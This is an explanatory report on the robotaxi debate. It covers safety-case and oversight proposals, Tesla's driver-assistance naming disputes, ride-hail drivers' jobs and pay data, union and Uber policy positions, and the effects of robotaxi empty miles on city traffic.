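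People who want safety proven first also want the safety case to cover what happens when a car meets conditions its makers didn't design it for. A pilot is responsible for judging when the weather is too bad to fly, but a driverless car has to detect unsuitable conditions itself and respond safely.

UL 4600 lets the company define what "safe" means, so the quality of a safety case depends heavily on who reviews it. One draft federal bill would require companies to have a safety case but let them keep it private unless the government asked for it. Brooks compared this to a quiz that companies "write themselves, grade themselves, and never have to turn in". Waymo and Aurora have publicly described their methods but have not released all the evidence behind them. Koopman also has a stake in the demand for safety cases, since he led the writing of UL 4600.

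The critics therefore want independent auditors as well. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, asked in February for safety oversight as strong as aviation's. But aviation regulators have also relied too much on manufacturers. They let Boeing's staff do much of the certification of the 737 Max, and two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

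Requiring companies to report mileage would be much simpler. They have to report crashes to NHTSA but not how far their cars have driven. IIHS identified 159 police-reportable crashes involving automated cars from 2021 to 2024, but 70 of them involved companies other than Waymo, and IIHS could not calculate crash rates for those companies because it did not have their mileage. Brooks also wants the government to collect reports of dangerous incidents that did not end in a crash. He wants Congress to put the reporting rules into law because NHTSA could revoke its Standing General Order at any time.

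Staged permits would require a company to show good results at each step before removing the safety driver, charging fares or adding cars. California already issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment. Texas had no such system when Tesla was about to start its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, and Koopman wrote that nobody outside the company could know whether the cars would be safe.

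Mileage reports need not delay companies, but a compulsory audit or a permit that officials can refuse might, so RAND's warning about the harm of waiting applies to those two measures. The amount of harm depends on how much proof is enough, which the critics rarely specify. Yoshida and Koopman want the cars to meet "the expectations of all stakeholders", which gives a company no clear way to tell when it has passed.

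### "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving"

Critics have said for years that the names of Tesla's driver assistance systems encourage people to stop watching the road. Tesla replies that it tells drivers in its manuals and warnings to stay attentive, and that pilots also have to supervise an aircraft's autopilot.

In 2018 the Center for Auto Safety and another consumer group asked the Federal Trade Commission, which polices advertising, to investigate Tesla's use of the name "Autopilot". The commission had brought no case by the end of 2025. NHTSA concentrated on how the system worked. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million cars to add stronger warnings for inattentive drivers. The following April NHTSA wrote that the name might lead people to trust the system too much, but it did not make Tesla change the name.

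In July 2022 California's DMV accused Tesla of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving", and a state law against deceptive names for driver assistance took effect in 2023. Tesla added the word "Supervised" to "Full Self-Driving" in 2024. In December 2025 an administrative judge found that Tesla's marketing had been misleading and recommended suspending its licences to make and sell cars in the state for 30 days. The DMV instead gave Tesla time to comply, and dropped the threatened suspension in February 2026 after the company stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing. Tesla kept the name "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", then sued to overturn the finding.

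Brooks sees the names as part of a larger "Level 2 Loophole". Many rules for automated cars apply only from Level 3, so a company can avoid them by keeping a human legally responsible, however much the software does. He notes that Level 2 systems have been involved in far more deaths and injuries than all the higher levels together. People drive many more cars with Level 2 systems, so these totals do not show which kind is more dangerous per mile. But a law covering only driverless cars would not address the systems involved in most of the harm so far.

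Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, told senators in February that "there are no self-driving or driverless cars" because the companies that develop and deploy them are the drivers, according to ABC7 News' *Tesla, Waymo defend autonomous vehicle safety as Congress weighs federal standards*.

### The companies' reply

Companies and their allies repeatedly complain that people expect more of software than of human drivers. Most people pass a short road test once, often as teenagers, and nobody asks them for a safety case. NetChoice, a technology trade group, points out that no federal database records a person who speeds through a school zone. In *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* (2026), the trauma doctor Slotkin blames part of the double standard on people's belief that they drive better than average.

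The comparison is fair for a single car, but thousands of other cars do not share a teenager's mistake. A fleet that runs the same software is more like an aircraft model, which regulators certify before it carries passengers.

The companies also warn that rules written too early can lock in the wrong design. The federal standards that assume a steering wheel are an example. A bill in New Jersey would require cameras and at least two other kinds of sensor, which would effectively ban Tesla's camera-only robotaxis even if they proved safe, according to Axios. This is a good objection to laws that specify equipment, but a weaker one to a safety case, in which the company chooses its sensors and has to show that they are good enough.

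Few large companies oppose federal rules altogether. Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, called for federal standards in 2026, and Farrah (2026), who heads the industry's trade association, asked the Senate for a national framework.

### Since the 2025 and 2026 crash figures

The latest evidence has changed what some critics emphasise. IIHS, whose study found 68% fewer crashes for Waymo, accepts that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". But its president, David Harkey, says the current data collection system could not continuously monitor a large expansion. Streetsblog USA (2026) reported the same study as proof that Waymo had met a standard that was far too low.

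Yoshida and Koopman now call fewer collisions "table stakes", a minimum a company must meet before it can claim to be safe. They put more weight on cars that drive into floods or pass stopped school buses, and on fixes that did not work. The Argument replies that such mistakes mean little until someone compares how often they happen with how often the cars avoid a crash a human would have had.

Koopman has not accepted the companies' figures either. In *Limitations of Robotaxi Safety Claims with Phil Koopman* (2026), an October podcast from the Center for Auto Safety, he criticised the human-driver benchmarks, especially those from the Covid years. He also noted that empty robotaxis make injury rates look better because they have no passengers to hurt. In November, after California barred Waymo from freeways, the Center's *Autonomously Unsafe?* (2026) accused the company of leaving out crashes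 with pedestrians and cyclists, although Waymo's earlier studies had counted them separately. The same episode argued that engineers cannot fully verify AI systems in advance, so companies end up testing them on the public.

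## Drivers' jobs and the unions' case

The Teamsters and the groups that represent taxi and ride-hail drivers object to robotaxis mainly because they replace drivers, and even a perfect safety record wouldn't change that. The Teamsters want a person in every automated vehicle. Kris DeBuck, who represents UPS workers for the union, told Washington State legislators in 2025 that "a human operator should remain in all AVs regardless of the automation level", according to Understanding AI's *Unions want to ban driverless taxis*.

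The Teamsters union's members drive trucks, delivery vans and taxis, and it worries about jobs in all three. In 2023 a retired Teamster appealed against a 44-space staff car park that Waymo wanted to build in San Francisco. He feared the company would later use the site for driverless deliveries. Waymo said it had no such plan, but the city's supervisors unanimously rejected the car park.

### Debts, immigrant workers and who gains

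Ride-hail drivers usually supply their own cars. In 2018 the economists James Parrott and Michael Reich reported to New York City's taxi regulator that about nine in ten of the city's app drivers were immigrants. Most drove full-time, and about four in five had acquired a car to do the work. A driver who gets fewer fares still has to pay the car loan and insurance.

Taxi drivers have already been through one such change. New York limits the number of yellow taxis by requiring each to have a medallion, a licence that the owner can sell or borrow against. At the peak in 2014, a medallion cost about $1 million. Quartz describes how Uber did not replace taxis at once, but medallion prices kept falling as it grew, leaving drivers who had borrowed to buy one owing more than it was worth. Several New York drivers killed themselves in 2018. After members of the New York Taxi Workers Alliance went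 on hunger strike in 2021, the city agreed to guarantee reduced loans of up to $170,000 each.

San Franciscans made the same comparison when Cruise and Waymo sought to expand. *Understanding and addressing the resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)* (2023) quotes one resident who wrote that many taxi drivers had still not recovered from the pandemic and the arrival of Uber and Lyft. Another expected the companies to move people from driving into call centres, where they would be easier to exploit and harder to organise.

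Many ride-hail drivers now belong to unions. Marinelli (2026) reports in *Massachusetts Rideshare Drivers Rally for First-Ever Union Contract* that Latino drivers are at the centre of a campaign for a first union contract in the state. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars* that the App Drivers Union, which represents more than 70,000 people there, helped persuade the governor's office to drop a provision that would have legalised robotaxis.

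Drivers also object that the money will go to a few technology companies. Bob Chouhan, who drives in Atlanta, summed up the companies' aim as "no workers, no wages" and rising profits, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Uber drivers in Atlanta report earnings slashed in half* (2026). He blamed both the robotaxis and the algorithms that set drivers' pay.

### How many people drive for a living

More than 4 million Americans drive for a living, de Rugy writes in Reason. About half drive heavy trucks, roughly a million drive delivery vans and other light trucks, and about half a million drive buses. There were 2,235,100 heavy-truck driving jobs in 2024, with median pay of $57,440 a year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Heavy and Tractor-trailer Truck Drivers*.

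Taxi, ride-hail and shuttle drivers and chauffeurs held 455,700 jobs in 2025, with median pay of $37,960, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Taxi Drivers, Shuttle Drivers, and Chauffeurs*. Many more people earn some money from this work. NBER's *Rideshare Entry and Taxi Industry Employment*, which draws on Census Bureau data, puts the number at about 200,000 in 2013 and more than 1.2 million by 2019. The higher figure includes people who drove for part of the year or alongside another job, who are mostly left out of the 455,700 jobs.

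The strength of the unions' case depends partly on how much drivers rely on the work. Worldwide, 61% of Uber's drivers and couriers use the app for less than 20 hours a week, according to Uber's *Unlocking the Promise of Autonomy* (2026). Many of them would lose a side income, which is less serious than losing a full-time job, though some rely on it between jobs. Full-time drivers with car loans, like most of those Parrott and Reich surveyed in New York, have much more to lose.

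### Job forecasts from 2016 to 2018

The best-known estimate of the jobs at risk comes from *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy*, a report White House economists published in December 2016. They took the number of people in each kind of driving job in 2015 and judged what share of those jobs automated vehicles could eliminate or substantially change.

| Type of work | Jobs in 2015 | Share at risk |
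|---|---|---|
| Heavy trucks | 1,678,000 | 80–100% |
| Light trucks and deliveries | 827,000 | 20–60% |
| School buses | 506,000 | 30–40% |
| Self-employed drivers | 364,000 | 90–100% |
| Taxis and chauffeured cars | 181,000 | 60–100% |
| City and intercity buses | 169,000 | 60–100% |

The shares add up to between 2.2 million and 3.1 million of the 3.7 million jobs. The economists gave school bus drivers a low share because someone would still have to look after the children. They were estimating what the technology might eventually do, not forecasting layoffs. They set no date, left out any new jobs, and warned that adoption could take decades.

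In 2017 the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body, estimated that the United States and Europe would need 50% to 70% fewer truck drivers by 2030, assuming that haulage companies switched quickly once driverless trucks were on sale. Goldman Sachs estimated in the same year that American drivers could lose 300,000 jobs a year at the peak of the transition.

Steve Viscelli, a sociologist and former truck driver, estimated in 2018 that a much smaller number of jobs were at risk, about 294,000, all of them in long-distance trucking. He assumed that trucks would drive themselves only on highways and that people would still drive the first and last few miles through city streets. He expected this to create new local driving jobs, but with lower pay. Also in 2018, a team led by Erica Groshen, a former head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, assumed that driverless vehicles would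 spread over several decades and projected that they would raise unemployment by 0.06 to 0.13 percentage points at the peak, between 2045 and 2050.

Forecasts of slower change have been more accurate so far. The official count of heavy-truck jobs rose from about 1.87 million in 2016 to 2.24 million in 2024. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects it to grow another 4% by 2034, and projects 9% growth in taxi, ride-hail and similar work between 2025 and 2035. Its earlier projections for truck drivers were, if anything, too low. *Employment growth in trucking expected to slow down* (Fisher, 2020) reports that the bureau projected 5% growth for 2018 to 2028, then cut that to 2% for 2019 to 2029. With four years left, a 50% fall by 2030 looks implausible, but it is too early to judge the predictions for the 2040s.

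Most of these forecasters expected the largest losses in trucking, partly because highways are simpler than city streets. But robotaxis arrived first, and Waymo was already giving hundreds of thousands of rides a week when Aurora ran its first driverless freight service in Texas in 2025. This makes official job figures a poor guide to what is happening, because ride-hail drivers are mostly independent contractors. When demand for their work falls, they aren't laid off but earn less per hour, drive longer or give up, which employment statistics may not show.

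### Pay in cities with robotaxis

The most detailed public figures on pay come from Gridwise, whose app helps drivers track their earnings. Its *How Are Robotaxis Affecting Driver Pay in AV Cities?* (2025) compared four robotaxi cities with the whole country between July 2024 and July 2025.

| | Pay per hour | Trips per hour | Pay per trip | Pay per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | −6.9% | −5.1% | −3.1% | +7.8% |
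| Austin | −5.3% | +1.3% | −5.3% | −7.0% |
| Los Angeles | −4.7% | −9.9% | +0.4% | −18.4% |
| Phoenix | −3.8% | +0.9% | −2.4% | −9.0% |
| Nationwide | +1.0% | −2.7% | +3.4% | +8.0% |

Hourly pay fell in all four cities while it rose nationally, as drivers had been saying. If robotaxis were taking their passengers, drivers should also have had fewer trips per hour, but that happened only in San Francisco and Los Angeles. Drivers in Austin and Phoenix were slightly busier and earned less for each trip. Waymo began in Austin that March and had just over 100 cars there in September, according to Molla in *Uber says it's doing better in markets where it has autonomous vehicles*. So few cars seem unlikely to have cut drivers' pay across the city by 5%.

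San Francisco is the most convincing case. The data company YipitData estimated that Waymo had 22% of the ride-hail market in its San Francisco service area by November 2024, the same share as Lyft, and a competitor of that size ought to affect drivers. Gridwise suggests that drivers made up for lower hourly pay by working longer, which would explain why their monthly pay rose. Trips fell even further in Los Angeles, though Waymo was newer there. Los Angeles also had severe wildfires in January 2025 and large immigration raids that June, either of which could have reduced demand for rides.

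Later data are less clear. Gridwise Analytics (2026) reported that, over the two years to the end of 2025, trips per hour fell by about 5% a year in five robotaxi cities, now including Atlanta, and by about 2.6% nationwide. Hourly pay fell in Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco but not in Austin or Atlanta.

By the second quarter of 2026, San Francisco drivers were earning 16% more per quarter than two years earlier, according to Gridwise's *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever*. The median passenger still paid $16.95 a trip, but the ride-hail companies' share had dropped from $3.10 to $1.64. The percentage the companies took fell in all five robotaxi cities and rose in the rest of the country.

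One possible explanation is that Uber and Lyft, competing with Waymo, kept fares down and gave up some of their own income to keep drivers. If so, the companies have absorbed part of the loss that drivers feared. But quarterly pay also rises when people work more hours or when those who drive least quit, and prices in general rose over the same two years. Gridwise says its comparison can't separate the effect of robotaxis from other changes in the market.

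Uber reports that drivers in San Francisco and Los Angeles, where Waymo competes with it, spent less of their time carrying passengers in 2025 and earned less per hour. In Austin, Atlanta and Phoenix, where robotaxis have shared its app with drivers, Uber says that trips are up and earnings "have stayed consistent". This account is hard to reconcile with the lower hourly pay that Gridwise reported in Phoenix, and Uber has not published the figures behind it.

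Uber also recruits fewer new drivers in Austin and Atlanta, and its chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, says the drivers there are busier and "making more money", according to The Rideshare Guy's *Uber Is Recruiting Fewer Drivers in Cities With Robotaxis*. Even if he is right, there is still less work for people. If a company stops recruiting as robotaxis arrive, existing drivers keep their income, but those who would have signed up lose the chance to work.

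### The Atlanta complaint of August 2026

On August 26, Liza Ramsey of the Atlanta Rideshare Drivers Union told the city council that drivers had seen lower pay, fewer fares and longer waits since Waymo arrived in June 2025. Waymo's cars had driven more than 5.4 million driverless miles in the city by March. The union asked for a fee on robotaxi rides, limits on the number of cars, more data from the companies and a ban on robotaxi pick-ups at the airport, according to Axios' *Atlanta rideshare drivers push back against robotaxis* (2026).

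Ramsey acknowledged that the union had no combined figures, only members' accounts and screenshots of earnings that they shared in a WhatsApp group. She said the cost of petrol, insurance and maintenance could also have played a part.

Some drivers' accounts suggest that their earnings began to fall before Waymo arrived. FOX 5 Atlanta reported in July that some drivers' earnings had halved within a year. But Chouhan told WSB-TV at a protest that his income had fallen by 40% since 2020, five years before Waymo carried its first paying passenger in Atlanta. In Nashville, before Waymo arrived, a driver told Nashville Scene that her pay for a 60-hour week had suddenly dropped from about $1,500 to between $600 and $800. Uber and Lyft drivers in California, where robotaxis are most common, said they were organising because of low pay, fuel prices and secretive pay formulas, according to *California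 rideshare drivers join counterparts in unionization push* (Buhl, 2026).

Drivers also compete with each other for trips, and Uber says more people are signing up on their own as unemployment and living costs rise. A driver who waits longer between fares can't tell whether robotaxis or new drivers are the cause.

Uber estimates that one robotaxi in California does the work of about four of its mostly part-time drivers, because the car is available for most of the day. At that rate, Waymo's Atlanta fleet, which Bloomberg put at 200 cars, would replace roughly 800 drivers. The 2,100 or more Waymos around San Francisco and in Los Angeles would replace about 8,400, or around 1% of the 800,000 ride-hail drivers that California legislators counted when they gave those drivers the right to unionise. The losses would fall on two urban areas, so the local effect would be much larger than 1%. In Atlanta,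 200 cars could plausibly take some fares, especially near the centre, but could hardly halve drivers' earnings across the region.

Uber's *Riders in Austin and Atlanta can now access Waymo autonomous rides* (2026) tells drivers that trip requests outside Waymo's operating area should not be affected. Researchers should therefore be able to get better evidence by comparing drivers who mostly worked inside the area with drivers who mostly worked outside it, before and after the launch. Petrol prices and changes to Uber's pay formula would affect both groups, as would the number of new drivers, at least roughly. Some drivers would move from one area to the other, which would make the effect look smaller than it is. Uber and Lyft have the necessary records, and Uber says it plans to support such research. For now, the evidence that robotaxis have lowered hourly pay is fairly good for San Francisco,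 weaker for Los Angeles and very thin for Atlanta.

### Wuhan and India

The same argument broke out in China in the summer of 2024. Baidu had more than 400 robotaxis in Wuhan and was charging 4 to 16 yuan for a trip that cost 18 to 30 yuan with a human driver. A local taxi company with 159 cars petitioned the city's transport authority to restrict the robotaxis. The company said that four of its cars had gone out of service since April because their drivers earned too little, and that robotaxis were taking work from people at the bottom of society. The petition spread online in July and set off a national discussion about jobs.

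The petition also blamed ordinary ride-hailing, reasonably, since Wuhan had tens of thousands of taxis and ride-hail cars. Baidu said its robotaxis had about 1% of the market, though it kept adding more in the city. Their very low fares depended on subsidies, so they were a poor guide to what a ride would cost once the service had to make money. Still, drivers had already seen ride-hailing companies use subsidised fares to win customers from taxis.

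India's government sided with drivers before they had anything to protest. Nitin Gadkari, the road transport minister, said in July 2017 that he would not allow driverless cars because a country with unemployment should not adopt technology that takes people's jobs. He repeated the refusal in December 2023. Gadkari also said India was short of trained commercial drivers, which weakens his case somewhat, since driverless vehicles could in principle fill that shortage.

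India has probably lost little from the policy so far. Drivers' wages are low there, so a robotaxi company would save less by replacing them than it would in places where drivers earn more. Uber makes a similar point about American cities, warning that operators may go first where drivers' pay and benefits are highest, so rules meant to protect drivers could speed up their replacement.

### Uber as partner and rival of Waymo

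Uber has more ride-hail drivers than any other company, though they are not legally its employees. It has more than 9.5 million contractors worldwide, according to *Uber CEO predicts most rides could be robot operated within 20 years* (Angelo, 2026). It is also among the biggest investors in replacing drivers with self-driving cars. Smart Cities Dive reported that Uber plans to buy at least 20,000 vehicles from the electric carmaker Lucid and up to 50,000 from Rivian, and that it offers robotaxis from Waymo, from Motional in Las Vegas and from Avride in Dallas.

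Uber depends on Waymo more than Waymo depends on Uber, and it earns nothing when passengers book with Waymo directly. Waymo has its own app in San Francisco and Los Angeles, and it chose to launch without Uber in Dallas and Orlando, which helped push Uber's shares down by 25%, according to Semafor's *Uber's $1 trillion plan for the post-driver world*. Waymo plans to bring its app to Atlanta in early 2028.

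This helps explain an unexpected alliance between Uber and a union in 2026. Uber asked lawmakers in New Jersey and Washington, DC, to require every robotaxi operator to run a "hybrid network" that also offers human drivers. In New Jersey its lobbyists proposed that people drive at least 85% of rides during a three-year pilot, according to *Uber tries to slow driverless cars by siding with union* (Sellers, 2026), which draws on Financial Times reporting. Under such a rule Waymo would have to arrange almost six rides with human drivers for each driverless ride. It has no human drivers, so it would need to recruit thousands or work through a company like Uber.

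Manny Pastreich, president of the New York-based service workers' union 32BJ SEIU, said the two sides had sometimes taken the same position and that their pressure had helped delay robotaxis. He does not expect Uber's support to last. A former Uber executive told the Financial Times that "for AVs to scale, drivers have to lose". Waymo says the hybrid rule is unnecessary because its cars already operate in the same cities as Uber and Lyft drivers.

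Harry Hartfield, who directs Uber's policy on autonomous vehicles, said the company would not get robotaxis into cities such as Chicago, Boston and New York without dealing with the hard questions, according to Axios' *Uber tries a different playbook with robotaxi policy push* (2026). In its policy paper, Uber admits that many drivers will have less work. It argues that human drivers can come out for a concert or a storm and go home afterwards, whereas a company using only robotaxis has to own enough cars for its busiest hour.

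Some independent work supports this. Robert H. Smith School of Business (2026) describes research by Tunay Tunca, Yi Xu and Daehoon Noh that found services with human drivers still attractive to passengers and investors. UCLA Anderson Review mentions a model in which drivers in a mixed fleet need not lose, and might gain, depending on how the company assigns rides. But the hybrid rule would leave Uber to decide which trips go to people and which to machines, and drivers already distrust its algorithms. A mixed network may be good for drivers, but a law requiring one would protect Uber's business more reliably than their pay.

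### The economists' reply

De Rugy answers the unions first by citing a 2015 paper by David Autor, an MIT economist, who argued that machines usually take over some of the tasks in a job and make the remaining tasks more valuable. When cash machines spread, banks could run a branch with fewer tellers, so they opened more branches, and tellers spent more time selling and advising. De Rugy expects something similar in transport, where people would still load goods, dispatch vehicles and handle the last part of a delivery.

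The example is less comforting than it was in 2015, because the number of American bank tellers has since fallen by roughly a third as customers moved to online banking. Driving is also a much larger part of a taxi driver's job than counting cash was of a teller's. Drivers do other useful work, such as helping passengers with luggage. GW Engineering's *How Waymo's Autonomous Taxis May Reshape Rideshare Employment* (2025) gives this as one reason researchers at George Washington University doubt that robotaxis will replace all drivers soon. But few passengers have been willing to pay much extra for such help. Autor's argument fits trucking better, especially in Viscelli's scenario, where people keep the local driving.

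Companies point to the jobs that robotaxis create. Burleigh (2026) reported Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, as saying that people still have to change tyres and calibrate sensors. Uber also cites jobs in fleet management and remote operations, but concedes that the new positions "are unlikely to absorb the majority of affected drivers". Uber has an interest in making a rapid change sound harmful, but the claim makes sense, because a robotaxi that needed as many workers as it replaced would have no cost advantage.

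Cheaper robotaxi rides could create work indirectly by leaving passengers with more money to spend on other things. When Uber made rides cheaper and easier to get, the number of people earning money by driving passengers rose sixfold in six years. Katharine Abraham and her colleagues, whose research produced that figure, also found that low-earning taxi drivers left the business faster once ride-hailing arrived, even as the industry boomed. A robotaxi boom would not require more drivers, so the benefit would go to passengers and the people who provide the other things they buy.

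Passengers have yet to see most of the savings expected from robotaxis. S&P Global projected that robotaxis would need to charge about $1 a mile to make money at scale, while Gridwise Analytics put the price of a ride with a human driver at about $3.25 a mile. In Austin and Atlanta, a Waymo booked through Uber costs the same as a ride with a human driver, and Uber acknowledges that robotaxis have not yet made travel more affordable. In one of the models UCLA Anderson Review describes, prices may not fall even when costs do.

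The economists' claim that the change will be slow is better supported. S&P Global does not expect robotaxis to overtake human ride-hail drivers in the United States until about 2041. Khosrowshahi thinks most rides could be driverless within 20 years, and robotaxis still made up less than 0.5% of Uber's trips in September 2026. Many drivers will have changed jobs or retired before then, as people in this work often do anyway. But a slow national transition does little to help a San Francisco driver with four years left on a car loan if robotaxis spread faster there.

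### Remedies

Everyone supports retraining, but the companies have offered little so far. Waymo is paying for 28 technician scholarships, according to its *Partnering with TechForce to support the workforce behind fully autonomous ride-hailing* (2026). It has also offered to create a $20 million fund for displaced drivers. If each of its roughly 3,600 cars replaced four drivers, the fund would provide about $1,400 per driver, enough for a short course but not to pay off a car loan.

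The Atlanta union proposes a fee of 50 cents to $1 on each robotaxi ride to finance a "driver transition fund" for training and grants. Massachusetts introduced a similar fee in 2016, charging 20 cents per ride-hail trip and setting aside 5 cents of it to help the taxi industry adapt. If Atlanta's 200 Waymos give an average number of rides, the union's fee would bring in about $700,000 to $1.4 million a year. Divided among 800 displaced drivers, that would be roughly $900 to $1,800 each per year. The union admits that it can't show who has lost income because of robotaxis, so the fund would need some other rule for deciding who qualifies.

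A levy on miles would also charge companies for driving their cars around empty, which a fee on rides does not. A 2017 Massachusetts bill proposed charging self-driving cars at least 2.5 cents a mile, mainly to pay for roads. A nationwide levy of 2.5 cents would raise about $5 million a year from Waymo, based on the 210 million miles a year it was driving in spring 2026. Either charge would make robotaxis more expensive and so delay the cheaper rides economists promise, but at these rates the effect would be minor.

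Some cities would rather slow the spread of robotaxis directly. A revised bill in Washington, DC, would limit each operator to 200 cars and give ride-hail drivers and contractors who maintain robotaxis the right to bargain collectively (Rogers, 2026, *DC Bill Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers' Right to Organize*). Bargaining has an advantage over the other remedies because drivers could use it to contest low pay and opaque algorithms, even where robotaxis aren't the cause.

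The Teamsters' preferred remedy is to require human operators, and legislators in several states have introduced bills to do so. A proposed Minneapolis ordinance would require a "safety monitor" in each driverless car, paid at least the minimum wage (Rogelberg, 2026, *Minneapolis is pushing for drivers to sit behind the wheel of Waymos*). At the median taxi driver's wage of $18.25 an hour, a monitor for 16 hours a day would cost about $107,000 a year per car, before benefits. No robotaxi company could pay that and still charge less than an ordinary taxi, so Understanding AI calls such a requirement "effectively a ban".

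Unions may support requiring a human operator in every robotaxi because the rule would, in effect, ban the service. A ban would preserve existing jobs for as long as it lasted, which no retraining scheme can guarantee, and would cost the government almost nothing. Passengers would later pay higher fares than they would have with robotaxis, and road users would be exposed to any crashes that robotaxis would have prevented. If a company did accept the rule, the new job would be to watch a machine that rarely needs help, for an hourly wage, in a car the worker doesn't own.

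## The case for cities with fewer cars

Some transport planners, climate groups and writers want fewer cars in cities, and a driverless car takes up as much of the street as any other. They would object to robotaxis even if the cars never crashed and put no driver out of work. David Zipper took this view in a Bloomberg column, *Cities Like NYC Shouldn't Fall For Robotaxi Hype* (2026), after New York let an eight-car Waymo pilot lapse.

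These critics predict that cheap, comfortable rides will add traffic, partly because the cars drive around empty between passengers. They also expect robotaxis to take riders from buses and trains, and to distract officials from slowing traffic and improving public transport. Hatlestad (2026), who campaigns with the climate group San Diego 350, argues in *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure* that electric motors don't solve the problem. Electric cars still shed dust from their tyres and brakes and hold up the buses behind them, and California's climate plan depends on each resident driving 25% fewer miles by 2030 than in 2019.

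The critics differ over what to do. In *Robotaxis in NYC*, the campaign group Open Plans questions whether self-driving cars belong at all in a city where most people walk or take public transport. The Coalition for Smarter Growth, a planning group in Washington, DC, backed a bill to legalise them in *Support for the B26-0684* (2026), but wanted the bill to keep a tax on every mile the cars drive.

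### Empty miles

*Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles* (Abdelhalim, 2026) used reports that robotaxi companies file with California regulators to study 13.8 million Waymo trips between August 2023 and December 2025. The cars drove 86 million miles but had a passenger for only 53.6% of them. They drove the rest on the way to a pick-up, while moving to another area or while waiting for a request.

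Waymo has become more efficient. The share of its cars' miles driven with a passenger rose from 36% in August 2023 to between 55% and 57% in mid-2025, and has stayed there since. Empty miles per trip fell from 5.1 to 2.8. Zoox, which has a much smaller fleet, drove 56.7% of its miles empty in June 2026, according to Platform Aeronaut's *Operating activity*.

Uber and Lyft drivers also spend more than 40% of their miles without a passenger, according to an earlier estimate that Abdelhalim cites. Zipper said in Streetsblog California's *Why, Robot* (2026) that industry insiders had assured him robotaxis would do far better. Abdelhalim said one reason they don't is that Waymo sends its cars out from depots, while human drivers start from homes scattered around the city.

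A robotaxi's effect on traffic depends on what it replaces. At the end of 2025, an average Waymo trip in California included about 3.6 miles with a passenger and 2.8 miles without one.

| What the passenger would otherwise have done | Car miles without the robotaxi | Car miles with it | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taken an Uber or Lyft that drives 40% of its miles empty | 6.0 | 6.4 | 0.4 |
| Driven their own car | 3.6 | 6.4 | 2.8 |
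| Taken a bus, walked, cycled or stayed at home | 0 | 6.4 | 6.4 |

Replacing an Uber with a Waymo hardly changes traffic, and it cuts emissions if the Uber ran on petrol. Replacing a private car with a Waymo increases the distance driven by more than three-quarters. Waymo's trips carry 1.4 people on average, but its cars also drive some miles empty, so they average about 0.8 passengers while on the road, compared with at least one person, the driver, in a private car.

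There are still too few robotaxis to change a whole city's traffic much. In a USC Schaeffer Center survey, 5% of people in Los Angeles had used one in the past year, and 28% had used Uber or Lyft. In Washington, even 2,400 robotaxis would make up less than 0.5% of the cars on the road at midday, according to the Institute for Progress' *Testimony* in support of the bill. The share would be higher on the busiest streets. The estimate comes from a tool built by a group that favours robotaxis.

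### What passengers would otherwise have used

The bottom row of the table matters most to the critics, and the evidence for it is thin. The data company YipitData followed 268 established Uber customers in Los Angeles, Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area who began using Waymo's app in late 2025. Their Uber trips fell by 13.8%, compared with 13.2% among customers in the same places who never tried Waymo. The Waymo users' total ride-hail trips rose by 11%.

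This suggests that many Waymo rides did not replace Uber rides. Some probably replaced a bus ride, a walk or a drive in the passenger's own car, and others were new trips, but ride receipts can't show how many there were of each. The group was small and had used Uber unusually often. People may also have tried Waymo because they were already going out more.

Research on Uber and Lyft gives a better idea of what could happen if robotaxis became common. 48 Hills (2024) reported a University of California, Davis study in which more than half of rides either replaced greener travel, such as public transport and walking, or added car trips. Uber told investors before its 2019 stock-market listing that it aimed to replace both private cars and public transport "one use case at a time". But researchers disagree about the effect on public transport as a whole. *Impacts of Ride Hailing on Energy and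 the Environment* (2024) describes some studies that found ride-hailing took passengers from public transport and others that found it added passengers in certain places, because people used the cars to reach a station.

In 2024 Waymo claimed that 36% of its San Francisco riders had used its cars to connect to other transport, according to *Waymo says…* (2024). That figure counts riders who had done so, perhaps only once, and doesn't measure how many trips began or ended at a station.

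The critics' assumption that rides will be cheap is also still a forecast. At today's fares, few people who take the bus could afford a robotaxi every day. If fares fell to S&P Global's projected $1 a mile, a short ride would cost little more than one bus ticket, and a couple sharing it would pay less than they would for two. Bus companies would then have much more reason to worry about losing passengers.

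### The chauffeur experiments

Privately owned driverless cars could add more traffic than robotaxis, because an owner could send one on errands without paying a fare. Nobody can buy such a car yet, so Californian researchers gave households a chauffeur to simulate owning one.

Harb and colleagues began with a pilot of 13 households in the San Francisco Bay Area, where the chauffeured cars drove 82% further than usual. The pilot did not track every car a household owned, so it could have missed a fall in the use of the others. Harb, Malik and colleagues (2022) corrected this in *Simulating Life with Personally-Owned Autonomous Vehicles through a Naturalistic Experiment*, a larger study of 43 households around Sacramento between August 2019 and March 2020.

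Each household had a chauffeur for 60 hours a week. Nine households had one for two weeks, and the rest for one week. The chauffeur drove the family's own car and could run errands or take the car home alone. The household paid for fuel, parking and tolls but not for the driver. The researchers compared these weeks with the weeks before and after, and with an earlier travel survey.

Total miles rose by 60%. Miles in the chauffeured cars rose by 114%, while miles in the households' other cars fell by 53%. Trips with only the chauffeur on board, many of them made to avoid paying for parking downtown, accounted for 47.5% of the added miles. Excluding those trips, total miles rose by 33%. Public transport trips fell by about 70%, though only nine households had been making any.

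Retired people's mileage rose by 121%, compared with 18% for families with children. One participant, who could not drive because of a disability, had relied on public transport for every trip. With a chauffeur, their one-hour commute took half as long and they could go out when they liked. Planners who treat all the added miles as harmful overlook the benefit to people like this participant, which is why Harb and colleagues suggest exempting older and disabled people from some charges.

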